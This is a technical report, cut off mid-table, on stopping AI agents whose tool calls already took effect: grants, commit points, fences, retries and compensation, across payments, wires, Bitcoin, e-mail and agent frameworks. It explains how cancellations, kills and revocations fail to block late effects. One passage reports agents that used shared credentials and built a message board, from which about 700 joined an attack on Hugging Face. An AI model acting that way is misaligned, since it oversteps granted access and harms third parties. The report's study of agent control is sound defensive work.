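# Stopping an AI agent after its action has taken effect: withdrawal of authority, time limits and compensation

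## Grants, attempts, effects and compensation

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, send an e-mail, book a room or move money. Many of those tools act on systems that belong to someone else. A payment provider keeps its own ledger and an airline its own bookings, and the company that runs the agent can only request changes to them. The company can switch off its own software at any time, but the owners of those other systems control what happens to requests the agent has already sent.

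An *external effect* is a change outside the software that runs the agent, such as a payment, a published post, a file deleted from a customer's server or a message in a stranger's inbox. A draft e-mail in the agent's working memory does not count, because the operator can wipe it.

### How an agent causes an external effect

A *grant* is permission for the agent to cause stated effects under stated conditions. A manager who hands over the company card and says "one train ticket to Leeds, under £80, by Friday" has issued a grant. The card alone would also allow other purchases. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, make the same distinction for software, separating permission to use an interface from the consequences of using it. Permission to use a mail tool, for example, does not determine which mail goes to whom. A grant also differs from an approval, which Zhou and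 Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define as a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of a wider grant.

Permissions with such limits built in already exist in commerce. *Process payment credentials from an agent*, a manual page from the payment company Stripe, describes a token that an agent uses to let one seller charge a buyer's card, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The agent can revoke the token whenever necessary, after which the seller can't create payments with it. Here the agent gives the permission to the seller, but the permission has the parts a grant needs.

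An agent that holds a grant can make an *attempt*, which is one try at causing an effect. The model writes a tool call with its arguments (refund, order number, amount). The harness, the ordinary program wrapped around the model, turns the call into a network request and attaches a credential that identifies the caller. The provider checks the credential and accepts the request, sometimes placing it in a queue. It then changes its own records and, after that, sends an acknowledgement. Unless the agent queries the provider, it learns about the change only from this acknowledgement, which can be lost in transit.

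An agent's action can be stopped only up to its *commit point*, the last moment at which its effect can still be prevented. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, places this point where the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself, for example where a mail system takes over a message for delivery. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls it the effect frontier and notes that it can come before the provider reports completion, or before the change is visible to anyone. It may therefore already be too late to stop an action while a status page still reads "processing". A request is *in flight* from when it is sent until it passes its commit point or ends in some other way, such as a refusal.

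### A refund with a lost acknowledgement

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The shop's operator grants the agent authority to issue one refund of $1,000 to one customer, and the grant expires at 12:10:00.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The agent sends the refund request to the payment provider. |
| 12:00:02 | The operator withdraws the grant. |
| 12:00:03 | The provider commits the refund. Its acknowledgement never arrives. |
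| 12:00:10 | A retry is due to go out. |
| 12:10:00 | The grant would have expired. |

At 12:00:05 the operator knows that the grant is gone and has received no answer. The shop has lost $1,000, but the operator's screen doesn't show it. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) opens with almost the same events, except that the permission disappears after the refund has committed. Here it disappears one second before the refund commits, which makes it harder to say whether the refund was proper.

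*Withdrawal*, which security engineers usually call revocation, ends a grant early by a deliberate act. *Expiry* ends it at a time fixed when the grant was issued, and needs no further message. A hotel key card expires at noon on the day of departure, but the front desk can withdraw it sooner if the guest loses it. A *lease* is a grant that lapses after a fixed term unless someone renews it, like a parking session that the driver can extend. In the refund case, expiry would not stop the retry, which is due nine minutes and fifty seconds before the grant expires.

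Withdrawing a grant helps only if a system that can block the action receives notice of it. A *fence* is a check at the system that produces the effect, and it refuses any request that relies on a withdrawn grant. If the operator's withdrawal at 12:00:02 changed only a record in the shop's own database, the provider had no basis for refusing the refund a second later.

A *retry* is a further attempt at the same effect. Software retries constantly because networks drop messages, and mostly this is harmless. But if the first attempt at a payment went through, a retry may charge the customer again. The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the sender keeps the same across retries so that the receiving service performs the operation only once. A caller who is cut off while ordering by phone does the same thing by ringing back and saying "this is order 4417 again". In the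 example from Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a request fails on a broken connection, the sender repeats it with the same key, and the customer pays once. The key does not affect whether the sender still has permission, and Marla and Bhatnagar treat preventing duplicates and checking permission as separate obligations.

*Reconciliation* means finding out and recording what an earlier attempt did, without making a new one, as people do when they check their bank statement before paying the plumber a second time. Until the shop knows the outcome, it has to treat its allowance of one refund as possibly spent. A *reservation* serves this purpose. It is part of a limit, such as a budget, that the operator sets aside for an effect before it happens and holds until the outcome is known. Hotels do the same when they block a sum on a guest's card at check-in. Zhou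 and Zhang point out that when a purchase has timed out, releasing the allowance early could let a second purchase through, and holding it forever could block useful work.

### Four acts that people call stopping

An operator who wants to "stop" the refund agent might withdraw the grant, cancel the request, kill the agent's process or compensate for the refund. These actions affect different things, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

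Withdrawing the grant changes what the agent may do from now on, but does not affect requests already in the provider's queue. Zhou and Zhang write that revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a submitted request, and that preventing the request's effect takes coordination with the service executing it. In the shop's case, the withdrawal at 12:00:02 should block the retry, provided something checks the grant before the retry takes effect. The refund already being processed went ahead.

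*Cancellation* is a request that a system stop work it has already accepted. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, a server may ignore a cancellation if the work has finished or the request cannot be cancelled, and the notice may arrive after the work is done. Even a server that complies may do so slowly. In the protocol's Ruby toolkit, cancellation does not forcibly end a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check for the notice and exit early. The shop's operator never sent a cancellation. One sent at 12:00:02 would have had one second to arrive and take effect.

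Killing the process ends a program on the operator's own machine, but the provider may not notice and continues with whatever it has accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026) write in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a process's exit shows only that this process has ended, not whether its authority has escaped into remote tasks, credentials, scheduled triggers or queues. Killing the process may not even prevent a retry. Marla and Bhatnagar ran simulated refunds on Temporal, a workflow engine that stores a job's state so that the job survives a crash. They killed the worker before it could acknowledge its step, and after a two-second timeout Temporal handed the retry to a different process, which is what its users normally want.

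A stop button inside the harness is gentler than a kill, but it too is meant to prevent new work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets the standard that once the harness has accepted a stop, no tool starts and no further request goes to the model. This is useful and not trivial to build, since the stop races against tools, retries and helper agents that are about to start. A harness could meet the standard at 12:00:02 and the refund would still commit at 12:00:03. Operators tend to expect more from a stop. Khan tested six agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found that each had at least one way of cancelling a run that let a tool's action take effect after the caller had seen the cancellation.

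*Compensation* is a new action that offsets an earlier effect without erasing the fact that it happened. The standard example is a refund for a wrong charge, which leaves both transactions on the customer's statement. Database researchers have worked with compensating actions since the 1980s, under the name "sagas". In the shop's case, the unwanted effect is itself a refund, so compensating for it means charging the customer $1,000.

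Stripe's refund rules show how cancellation gives way to compensation. Under *Refund and cancel payments*, a business can cancel an eligible card refund from the Dashboard, Stripe's web console, within 30 minutes of creating it. The commit point for such a refund evidently comes after its creation. Once cancellation is no longer available, Stripe's *Canceling a refund* instructs the business to create a new charge for the same amount. Either route may return the money to the shop's account, but the customer and an auditor would see a difference, because the new charge is a second external effect that somebody had to authorise. Some effects cannot be offset in this way, and Wei and Xiong class the disclosure of information as irreversible.

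### Why agents sharpen an old problem

Lost acknowledgements and late cancellations were problems in distributed systems long before language-model agents. Agents add to these problems because they act quickly. When Khan paused runs for human approval, a parallel action in the same step could finish before the framework returned control to a person, so nobody could have reacted in time. Agents also pass work to one another. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran a smart-home service in which an assistant had already read a planning agent's faulty schedule. Blocking the planner's output at that stage let through 13 faulty lamp commands per run, as many as doing nothing. Agents also run for a long time, leaving behind subtasks, scheduled jobs and delegated credentials that Zhu and Wang describe as routinely outliving the session that created them.

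Re-planning undermines the older remedies more than any other agent behavior. A conventional program retries a failed request unchanged, with the same idempotency key. After a timeout, an agent may instead change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool. Zhou and Zhang observe that the new attempt then no longer carries the old identifier. The shop's agent might send two refunds of $500, or issue store credit through a different service. The provider could not link these to the request from 12:00:00, so the idempotency key would not prevent a duplicate refund.

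### What the refund case leaves open

The refund was authorised when the agent sent the request but not when the provider committed it, so whether it counts as authorised depends on which moment the rules use. When Marla and Bhatnagar scored their simulated refunds, they counted requests that were properly admitted but committed after the withdrawal separately from requests that the system should never have admitted. That distinction seems fair to the agent, but it will be less reassuring to an operator who withdrew the grant because the customer turned out to be a fraudster.

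The grant is no longer in force, which is a reason not to retry the refund. But the operator cannot yet tell whether the first attempt succeeded, and the shop may still owe the customer the money. If the first attempt did succeed, a retry without the original key could refund the customer twice, for a total of $2,000, unless the provider has another check. Marla and Bhatnagar define a separate permission for asking the provider what happened to the first request, and this permission remains after the right to issue refunds ends.

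The agent's grant does not allow it to repair the error by taking $1,000 from a customer's card. The grant covered one refund and ended at 12:00:02. Somebody has to decide that the charge is justified and give someone the authority to make it.

The agent lost its permission at 12:00:02, but its request still moved $1,000 one second later. Zhu and Wang count an agent as stopped only when the withdrawn authority has "lost every remaining path to a future protected effect". By that test, an agent whose process died at 12:00:04 has still not stopped at 12:00:05 if its retry is waiting in a queue and nothing between the queue and the provider's ledger would refuse it.

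## Finding how far the effect has gone

An operator who has just stopped an agent needs to know how far each of its effects has gone, because different remedies work at different stages. Withdrawing the agent's authority can block a refund that it has only planned, but not one that has already reached the customer's bank. Compensating too early also does harm. If the shop charges a customer $1,000 to offset a refund that never went through, the customer loses $1,000.

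### Six stages

Most external effects pass through six stages, though a fast system may go through several in a few milliseconds. An effect is *proposed* when the model has written the tool call but nothing has left the operator's software. It is *reserved* when someone has set aside money, stock or part of a budget for it, and *sent* when the request has gone out. It is *accepted but pending* when the provider has accepted the request but has not made the effect final, and *committed* once it has passed the commit point. The last stage depends on the kind of effect. A payment is *settled* when the money has moved between the institutions, and information is *disclosed* when someone outside has it.

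| Stage | Withdrawing the grant | Cancelling the request | Compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Blocks the effect if the harness checks the grant before sending | Unnecessary; the operator discards the call | Nothing to offset |
| Reserved | Blocks the effect, but may leave the reserved amount tied up | Frees the reserved amount if no request to use it has gone out | Nothing to offset yet |
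| Sent | Works only if the provider checks the current grant on arrival | Works if it arrives in time | Premature, since the effect may never happen |
| Accepted but pending | Works only if the provider checks the grant again before committing | Works if the provider supports it and has time to act | Premature |
| Committed | Too late for this effect; can block later ones | Fails unless the provider agrees or a rule allows it | Can offset many effects, under separate authority |
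| Settled or disclosed | Too late for this effect; can block later ones | Rarely available | Can return an equal sum of money; can only limit the harm from disclosed information |

A reservation may exist only in the operator's own records, where it can be released without loss to anyone, or it may be on someone else's system. A hold on a customer's card is one step towards a payment, but it is already an external effect because the customer can't spend that money. If the operator withdraws the agent's grant of authority but forgets to release the hold, the payment stops but the money remains unavailable to the customer.

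A single task can have effects at several stages. A travel agent program may have paid for the flight and put a hold on the hotel while its e-mail to the restaurant is still a draft. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry stored state from one session to the next, gives the examples of a half-completed purchase and a deletion request that has reached only some of the copies. It argues that every external commitment must stay traceable to the internal state that authorised it. Without such a record, the operator cannot list the effects or tell what stage each has reached. The record may well be missing, since research in the 435 works coded for the survey concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it or recovering from mistakes in it.

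### Why the commit point can pass unseen

A provider has good reason to acknowledge a change only after making it. If it confirmed a refund and then crashed before recording the refund, it would have misled the shop. So even a well-designed system has an interval, usually very short, in which the effect is final but nobody outside the provider knows about it.

Cui, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody*, deliberately created this situation in a prototype for approving bitcoin withdrawals. They let the system record a permission to sign and then withheld the reply. In one trial they closed the connection, and in another they killed the program waiting for the reply. The permission stood both times, and a new program later recovered it.

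Visible changes are an even poorer guide than the acknowledgement, because they can come before or after the commit point. Some come before it. A card hold often appears in the customer's banking app as a pending charge although the seller has not taken the money, and a deleted file disappears from its folder at once although many storage services keep it in a bin for weeks. With e-mail, the visible change tends to come after the commit point, since the recipient's mail server may have accepted the message hours before anyone opens it. The operator therefore has to find the event after which the provider's own rules no longer let the sender back out, and that event differs between sectors.

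### Card payments and bank wires

A card payment can run in two steps. The seller first places a hold, or authorisation, which reserves the money on the buyer's card, and then *captures* the payment by taking the reserved money. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* gives the example of a hotel that authorises the full amount before the guest arrives and captures it at check-in. An online card authorisation at Stripe is usually valid for seven days. According to Airwallex, another payment company, the payment stays authorised until the seller captures or cancels it, or the authorisation expires.

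Cancelling a hold before capture is called *voiding* it. Stripe's *Cancel a PaymentIntent* says that a business can cancel a PaymentIntent, Stripe's record of a single payment, while the payment still lacks a card or a confirmation, while it awaits capture and, in rare cases, while Stripe is already processing it. Cancelling a payment that awaits capture releases the held money. It also makes any later operation on that record fail with an error, so an agent can no longer capture the payment.

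After capture, the seller has to issue a refund to return the money. PublicSquare's *Cancel Payments* sets the same rule for businesses on its platform, which cannot cancel a payment that has succeeded and must use the refund process. A seller can also capture only part of a hold. If the seller captures $60 of a $100 hold, Stripe automatically releases the other $40, and only the $60 is left to refund.

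A seller who lets an agent place holds but leaves capture to a person or a later step can gain several days to void a mistake. Meanwhile, customers can't use the held money, and a hold may lapse before anyone captures it. This arrangement helps buyers less, because the seller controls both capture and void. A buyer whose own agent has ordered the wrong thing can only ask the seller to void the hold.

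In the United States, section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code governs the cancellation of bank wires and other payment orders, which are instructions to a bank to pay somebody. The Code is a model statute that the states enact as their own law. The West Virginia Legislature's text, *Cancellation and amendment of payment order*, lets a sender cancel without the bank's agreement if the notice reaches the bank in time to give it "a reasonable opportunity to act" before it accepts the order. The commit point is therefore acceptance, but a notice that arrives just before it may be too late.

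The sender of a payment order usually has little time to cancel it. According to the official comments printed with the New Mexico Statutes' *Cancellation and amendment of payment order* (2018), a bank normally executes an order shortly after receiving it, unless the order names a later date. For a bank in the middle of the chain, executing means issuing its own order to the next bank. Banks also set cut-off hours for cancellations and need not act on one that arrives later.

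If the sender and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation must pass it too, unless the bank agrees to waive it. Suppose a company first revokes the credential its agent uses to send wires. If that credential was also the company's only way to verify messages to the bank, the company can no longer send a cancellation that the bank has to honour.

Once a bank has accepted the payment order, the sender can cancel it only if the bank agrees or a payment system rule allows it. A bank that has already passed the payment on must also cancel its own order to the next bank, or the cancellation has no effect. Acceptance by the beneficiary's bank, the last in the chain, settles the debt between payer and payee, so the code then allows cancellation only if the payment was unauthorised, duplicated an earlier one, went to someone with no right to it, or was too large. Even in these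 cases, the beneficiary's bank can refuse. If it agrees, the sender must cover the bank's losses, including reasonable attorney's fees.

In one case in the comments, a debtor who owed $10,000 ordered a payment of $1,000,000 by mistake. The bank could cancel and recover the money from the recipient, who might be entitled to keep the $10,000. In another, a bank sent the same $1,000,000 payment twice. If the payer owed $2,000,000, the recipient might keep both payments. The list covers a duplicate payment made when an agent retries, but not an operator's change of mind about a purchase.

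The same section also automatically cancels an order that no bank has accepted by the close of the fifth business day after its execution or payment date. According to the comments, this is meant to prevent an unexpected late acceptance of an order that the sender may have forgotten.

### Securities orders

If an investor tells a broker to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $20, the order is accepted but stays pending while nobody will sell at that price. The commit point is the *fill*, when the exchange matches the order with a seller. The trade binds both sides from then on, though settlement, the exchange of shares for money, happens one business day later for most US shares.

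A cancel request is a separate message, and a seller can fill the order before it arrives. The investor then owns the shares and the cancel fails. This happens often enough that FIX, the messaging standard that much of the industry uses, has a code for rejecting a cancel because it came too late. It also has a "pending cancel" status, which means the operator has requested a cancel but the order can still fill.

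Part of an order can commit before the rest. If 400 of the 1,000 shares have traded when the cancel arrives, it removes only the remaining 600. To get rid of the 400, the investor has to sell them at whatever the price is by then. A market order, which accepts the going price, usually fills at once in a busy stock and leaves almost nothing to cancel.

### Signed Bitcoin transactions

Bitcoin has no bank that could accept or refuse a cancellation. A payment is a signed transaction that spends coins received in earlier transactions. The computers on the network check that the signature is valid and that nobody has already spent the coins. They don't check whether the company that signed still approves, and the transaction has no place to record that. Anyone who holds a complete signed transaction can broadcast it, so an attacker who obtained one before the company paused all withdrawals can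 still broadcast it afterwards.

Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, explain that expiry and revocation block new signatures but do not cancel one that a signer has already released. A company that keeps other people's bitcoin can therefore safely stop a payment only before the signature leaves its control, which happens before the transaction is broadcast and later appears in a block. For this reason, Cui and colleagues put their check before signing and record permits and pauses in one shared journal. When they revoked the signer's authority after releasing a signed payment, Bitcoin Core, the network's main software, still accepted the payment.

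The only way to disable a released signature is to spend the same coins in another transaction first, so the old transaction has no coins left to spend. This works only as long as the newer transaction stays in the chain of blocks, and the network sometimes replaces its latest blocks with a competing set (a reorganisation).

Cui and colleagues tested this on a private test chain, where they could force reorganisations. They held back a signed withdrawal of 49,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) and confirmed a competing transaction that used the same coins. They then waited two, three or six blocks and authorised a new withdrawal from other coins. While the competing transaction stayed in the chain, the software rejected the old signature every time. When they forced the chain to drop that transaction, the software accepted both withdrawals at all three depths and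 put them in the same block, for a total of 98,000 satoshis. The tests don't measure how often this would happen on the public network, where deep reorganisations are rare. They do show that settlement in Bitcoin is a matter of degree: each further block makes a reversal less likely, but no fixed number of blocks rules it out.

A custodian can also delay a payout so that there is time to cancel it. Cui and colleagues describe an optional route for large payouts that first moves the money to a holding address. The payout can leave that address only after a set number of blocks, but a separately kept recovery key can pull the money back immediately. With delays of two and six blocks, customers waited three and seven blocks for money that would otherwise have arrived in one. This resembles a card hold but gives a weaker guarantee, because once the delay is over, a payout that someone has already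 copied out can get into a block before the recovery does. In one forced sequence, a reorganisation removed a confirmed recovery, the old payout got into a block before the recovery could return, and 100,000 satoshis went to the recipients.

### Messages and disclosed data

When the receiving mail server accepts an e-mail, it takes over responsibility for delivery, and the standard protocol has no command for taking the message back. The "undo send" button in some mail programs works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it, so it can only cancel a message that hasn't been sent yet.

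Delivery is final because the recipient now has a copy and may have read it, so access controls at the source no longer matter. Wei and Xiong point out that revoking someone's permission to read does not recall information already released, and Zhou and Zhang add that a result an agent has stored can remain after the agent loses access to the document it came from. A recipient may delete the file on request, but the sender can seldom confirm that no other copy exists, and nobody can delete what a person remembers. How much this matters depends on the recipient, because a business partner with a confidentiality agreement has a reason to cooperate that readers of a public web page don't have.

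Disclosure can also happen well before the final delivery. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a named recipient. It may process the records on the organisation's own machines or disclose them to another company by using a hosted service. An operator who stops the assistant while the report is a draft prevents the delivery, but if the assistant used the hosted service, the records have already left the organisation. The operator therefore needs to know which outside systems have received any of the data, which can't be determined from the state of the final message.

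The operator can sometimes make disclosed information useless, though nobody can make it secret again. This isn't possible for a leaked medical diagnosis, but a leaked password stops working once its owner changes it. The owner still has to find out whether anyone used the password before the change.

The operator often has more time when an agent deletes data, because the commit point comes only when the last recoverable copy is gone, which may be weeks after the agent emptied a folder. A quick search of bins and backups is more useful than arguing about whether the delete command succeeded, and it should happen before any scheduled clean-up removes the remaining copies.

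### Machines that need power to stop safely

So far in this report, a faster stop has always been better. Engineers in the machinery sector have had to write down the exceptions. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN 60204-1:2018* (2018), distinguishes them by what happens to the power to the actuators, the parts that produce movement.

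| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power, an uncontrolled stop | Off |
| 1 | Controlled stop, using power to bring the machine to rest | Off once it has stopped |
| 2 | Controlled stop | Still on |

Cutting the power at once can be the worst way to stop a machine. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the current fails. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path and loses power only once it has stopped.

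The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's assessed risks. The stop must end the dangerous movement "as quickly as practicable without creating other hazards". Power may stay on after an emergency stop if removing it would add risks, but the machine must then monitor its own standstill and, if the standstill fails, remove the power without creating a hazard. Resetting the emergency stop may permit a restart but must never cause one.

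The categories apply to agents only by analogy. Suppose an agent is moving a traveller to a later flight and has cancelled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one. Revoking its credentials at this point, as in category 0, leaves the traveller without a flight. In a category 1 stop, the agent would buy the new ticket before losing its credentials. Pausing the agent while its credentials still work corresponds to category 2. An operator who does this in an emergency should watch the agent closely, as the standard's exception requires for machines.

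A controlled stop makes sense only if the operator wants the agent to take its next step. If an attacker has taken over the agent, letting it finish may complete the theft, so cutting it off immediately is better despite the mess this leaves. The analogy with machines fails for requests that have already gone out. A machine's builder controls the power to its motors, but cutting off the agent has no effect on a payment provider that has accepted its request.

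### What the law treats as already done

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also distinguishes future acts from past ones. *Actual authority* is the authority that the principal, the person the agent acts for, has given the agent. *Apparent authority*, which many Commonwealth lawyers call ostensible authority, is the authority that an outsider can reasonably infer from the principal's own conduct. When a principal ends an agent's actual authority, the contracts that the agent has already made within it remain binding.

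Some contracts that an agent makes after its authority is revoked may still bind the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out the common-law rule that revocation does not by itself end apparent authority. A principal who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to an outsider who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. The paper cites the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* and an 1879 English case, *Drew v Nunn*, in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he still had to pay a trader who did not know of his insanity.

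A company's purchasing clerk has ordered paper from the same supplier for years. The company dismisses the clerk on Monday and tells nobody outside. If the clerk orders another $5,000 of paper from that supplier on Tuesday, the company will probably have to pay. A supplier new to the company would have a weaker claim, because the company had done nothing to suggest to that supplier that the clerk could buy on its behalf.

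Similarly, under the wire rule, a sender's death does not revoke a payment order unless the bank knows of the death and has a reasonable opportunity to act before accepting the order. In both settings the law protects the party who could not have known, so an operator who wants a withdrawal of authority to take effect against outsiders has to make sure they hear of it.

Whether any of this applies to an AI agent is unsettled, because the established cases concern people and software is not a legal person. A comment in the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. On that view, an order from the company's software is the company's own order, and withdrawing the software's authority is an internal matter that the supplier had no reason to know about. The company may well be bound under either theory, but the two could lead to different results when the software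 does something neither side would have expected. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but that dispute did not involve withdrawn authority.

Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture to close the gap. Each AI agent would have an entry in a legal registry. If the agent's authority were revoked, the system would notify the software of every participating counterparty, which would then refuse the agent's requests. The system would record when the authority legally ended and when the agent stopped acting, so that the parties could measure the interval and agree in advance who bears losses within it. Their contract could also provide that a recorded revocation counts as notice. This is a proposal, not current law. Blycha and colleagues accept that a registry entry would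 count as notice to outsiders who have signed no such contract only if legislation made it so.

### The refund at 12:00:02 and 12:00:03

The agent sends the request for the $1,000 refund at 12:00:00, and the shop's operator withdraws the grant two seconds later. No answer has come back, so the operator can't tell whether the request is still on its way or the provider has accepted it and the refund is pending. The withdrawal won't stop the refund in either case, because it has changed only the shop's own database.

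At 12:00:03 the refund is committed but probably not settled, since a card refund usually takes days to reach the customer's account. Some providers, such as Stripe, allow a short period for cancelling a refund. If the provider doesn't, the shop's only remaining option is compensation.

The operator's screen looks the same at both moments, so the accurate entry in the incident log at 12:00:05 is a range, "sent, possibly committed", with the time of the last evidence beside it. Writing "stopped" could lead someone to release the reserved $1,000 for another refund, and "refunded" could lead someone to charge the customer.

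The provider had received no notice of the withdrawal of authority when it committed the refund. Unless its contract with the shop says otherwise, the shop will find it hard to argue that the provider should have refused.

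## Withdrawing authority so that later attempts are refused

When the shop's operator withdrew the refund grant at 12:00:02, this changed only a record in the shop's own database. The agent's retry is due at 12:00:10 and will go through unless it has to pass a check that uses the updated record.

Zhu and Wang describe a procedure for putting such checks in place. The operator records the withdrawal, stops anyone from issuing new authority under the old grant, places a fence at every system that can produce the effect, and then deals with the jobs and credentials the agent has left behind. The order matters because fences take time to install, and an agent that can still obtain fresh credentials in the meantime can start work that the operator doesn't know to look for.

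### Recording the withdrawal and stopping new grants

In Zhu and Wang's scheme, every grant has a number called its *epoch*, and the system can trace every credential, subtask or queued job created under the grant back to that number. The operator withdraws the grant by raising the number, say from 7 to 8, in a ledger that survives a crash. Anything that still relies on epoch 7 now relies on a withdrawn grant. A new grant under epoch 8 requires a separate decision.

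If the operator's software kept the new number only in memory, a restart could bring the old grant back. The ledger entry also records a fixed list of the systems, queues and channels that any work under the old grant can reach. The operator needs this list to know where to put the fences, and a system missing from it will have no fence to block effects that travel through it.

From then on the issuer, the service that hands out credentials, refuses to create, pass on, reactivate or enlarge any authority under epoch 7. This step is easy to skip once the agent has stopped. Zhan and colleagues recount an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents that should have been isolated from one another used shared credentials for a software repository to build a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but halting those runs evidently did not change what the next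 ones could do. Within two days newly started agents had built another board, on which roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Placing the fences

Each system that can produce an effect needs its own fence, because a system that receives a request under epoch 7 may never check the operator's ledger. The system first verifies that the withdrawal is genuine, then stores a rule to refuse anything under epoch 7. It applies that rule at the point where it commits an effect. The system records the fence and its commits in one local sequence, so nobody has to compare the shop's clock with the provider's to tell whether an effect came before or after the fence.

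Suppose the payment provider supported such a fence and installed it at 12:00:04. The refund that committed at 12:00:03 would stand, and the provider would record that it had accepted the refund before the fence. The retry at 12:00:10 would still rely on epoch 7, so the provider would refuse it. If the provider had installed the fence half a second after the withdrawal, it would have refused the original refund as well, even though the agent sent it while the grant was valid.

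Zhan and colleagues built a fence of this type for smart-home devices. Their gateway takes a lock for the final check on a device command, and an incoming stop command needs the same lock, so permission can't change between the check and the commit. But the stop command still has to arrive in time. At the busiest site in their main tests, one command in a hundred took about 2.3 seconds or longer. The shop's refund committed one second after the withdrawal, so a stop command delayed that long would have arrived too late to block it.

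A shop can't install software inside its payment provider, but it can use the provider's controls. For example, disabling a key works as a fence if the provider checks the key again before it commits. Otherwise the shop has to put its own gate at the last point it controls, where requests leave for the provider. That gate would refuse the retry at 12:00:10 but could not stop the first request, which left at 12:00:00.

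### Queues, timers, delegated credentials and retries

For each thing an agent may leave behind, Zhu and Wang list what has to happen and what should leave the operator in doubt.

| What the agent left behind | What has to happen | What leaves the outcome in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job or retry | The queue and the worker that empties it refuse jobs under the old epoch | A worker that takes jobs without checking |
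| Timer, scheduled job or webhook (an automatic call triggered by an event) | The operator disables it and blocks any jobs it has already produced | A timer that nobody remembers |
| Delegated credential | The issuer rejects it, along with every credential derived from it | A service that relies on a cached copy |
| Task handed to another agent | That agent's own subtasks end or meet a fence | No list of those subtasks |
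| Reservation or prepared payment | The provider refuses to turn it into a final effect | A way to complete it that avoids the fence |

Emptying the queues would not be enough. In seven test workflows, Zhan and colleagues counted 76 harmful effects that were still preventable when an alert went off. The agents had issued only one of them by then, and the other 75 would have come from work that had not started, so there was nothing to cancel.

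A fence also blocks attempts that the agent has re-planned. Two $500 refunds in place of the original $1,000 refund would be refused because they rely on the withdrawn grant. The agent could still issue store credit through a different service unless that service also has a fence.

The simplest design for delegated credentials gives the agent a temporary handle that stops working when the grant ends. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Lingering Authority*. An agent might receive a handle to edit one extra file and lose it once the tests for that edit pass. The system rejected all ten attempts to reuse a handle after its grant had closed, while an otherwise matching system that never revoked handles allowed all ten. Both systems did equally well on the tasks. The test system handled one request at a time, but a system that handles several at once has to check the handle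 again immediately before the action takes effect. Otherwise, a call it approved just before the grant closed can still go through.

### Why cancelling, killing and revoking fall short

Zhu and Wang give an example in which an effect happens despite an operator's attempts to stop it. An agent has put a job in a durable queue and made a reservation with a provider. The operator receives a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. A worker on another machine then takes the job from the queue and makes the reservation final.

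The reply to a cancellation shows only that some system accepted the request. It can be wrong even about a command on the same computer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a test of pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect in all three trials.

A queued job can run without the process that created it. Revoking a token blocks its further use at any service that checks with the issuer. It may not affect a second token that the agent derived from the first, or a payment that the provider has already prepared and can complete without checking the token again.

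Zhu and Wang wrote a worker program that deliberately misbehaves to find out which step blocks a late effect. The operator's side intervenes only after the worker confirms that it has scheduled an effect. The worker acknowledges the cancellation but presents the effect anyway.

| What the operator's side did | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled and cut off new authority, without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
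| Cancelled, cut off new authority and added a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| The same, then restarted the ledger from disk | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a second process that had loaded the old records | 1 | Refused |

In the run without a fence, the scheduled effect still went through, even though the withdrawal was durable and correctly recorded and no one could have obtained new authority under the old grant. In another run, the system accepted one effect before the withdrawal and a second between the withdrawal and the fence. Both effects stood, and the ledger had to hold a receipt for each before the procedure could finish.

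These were single scripted runs on one machine, with harmless records in place of payments and no outside provider. They show that the fence is the step that refuses late requests, but they don't measure how often a real bank or mail service would let one through.

### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Most developers use the stop controls of an agent framework instead of building their own. The names of these controls suggest that the agent's actions will wait or end. Khan spells out the implied contract in four clauses:

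- While a run waits for approval, no action that the approval is supposed to hold back takes effect.
- An action that the operator rejects never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout, nothing further from that run takes effect.

No vendor promises all this in a formal specification, so Khan describes a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves the maintainers to decide which gaps are bugs. The main tests used small scripted workflows without a language model, so the results depended only on the framework.

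| Framework | Effect during an approval pause | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
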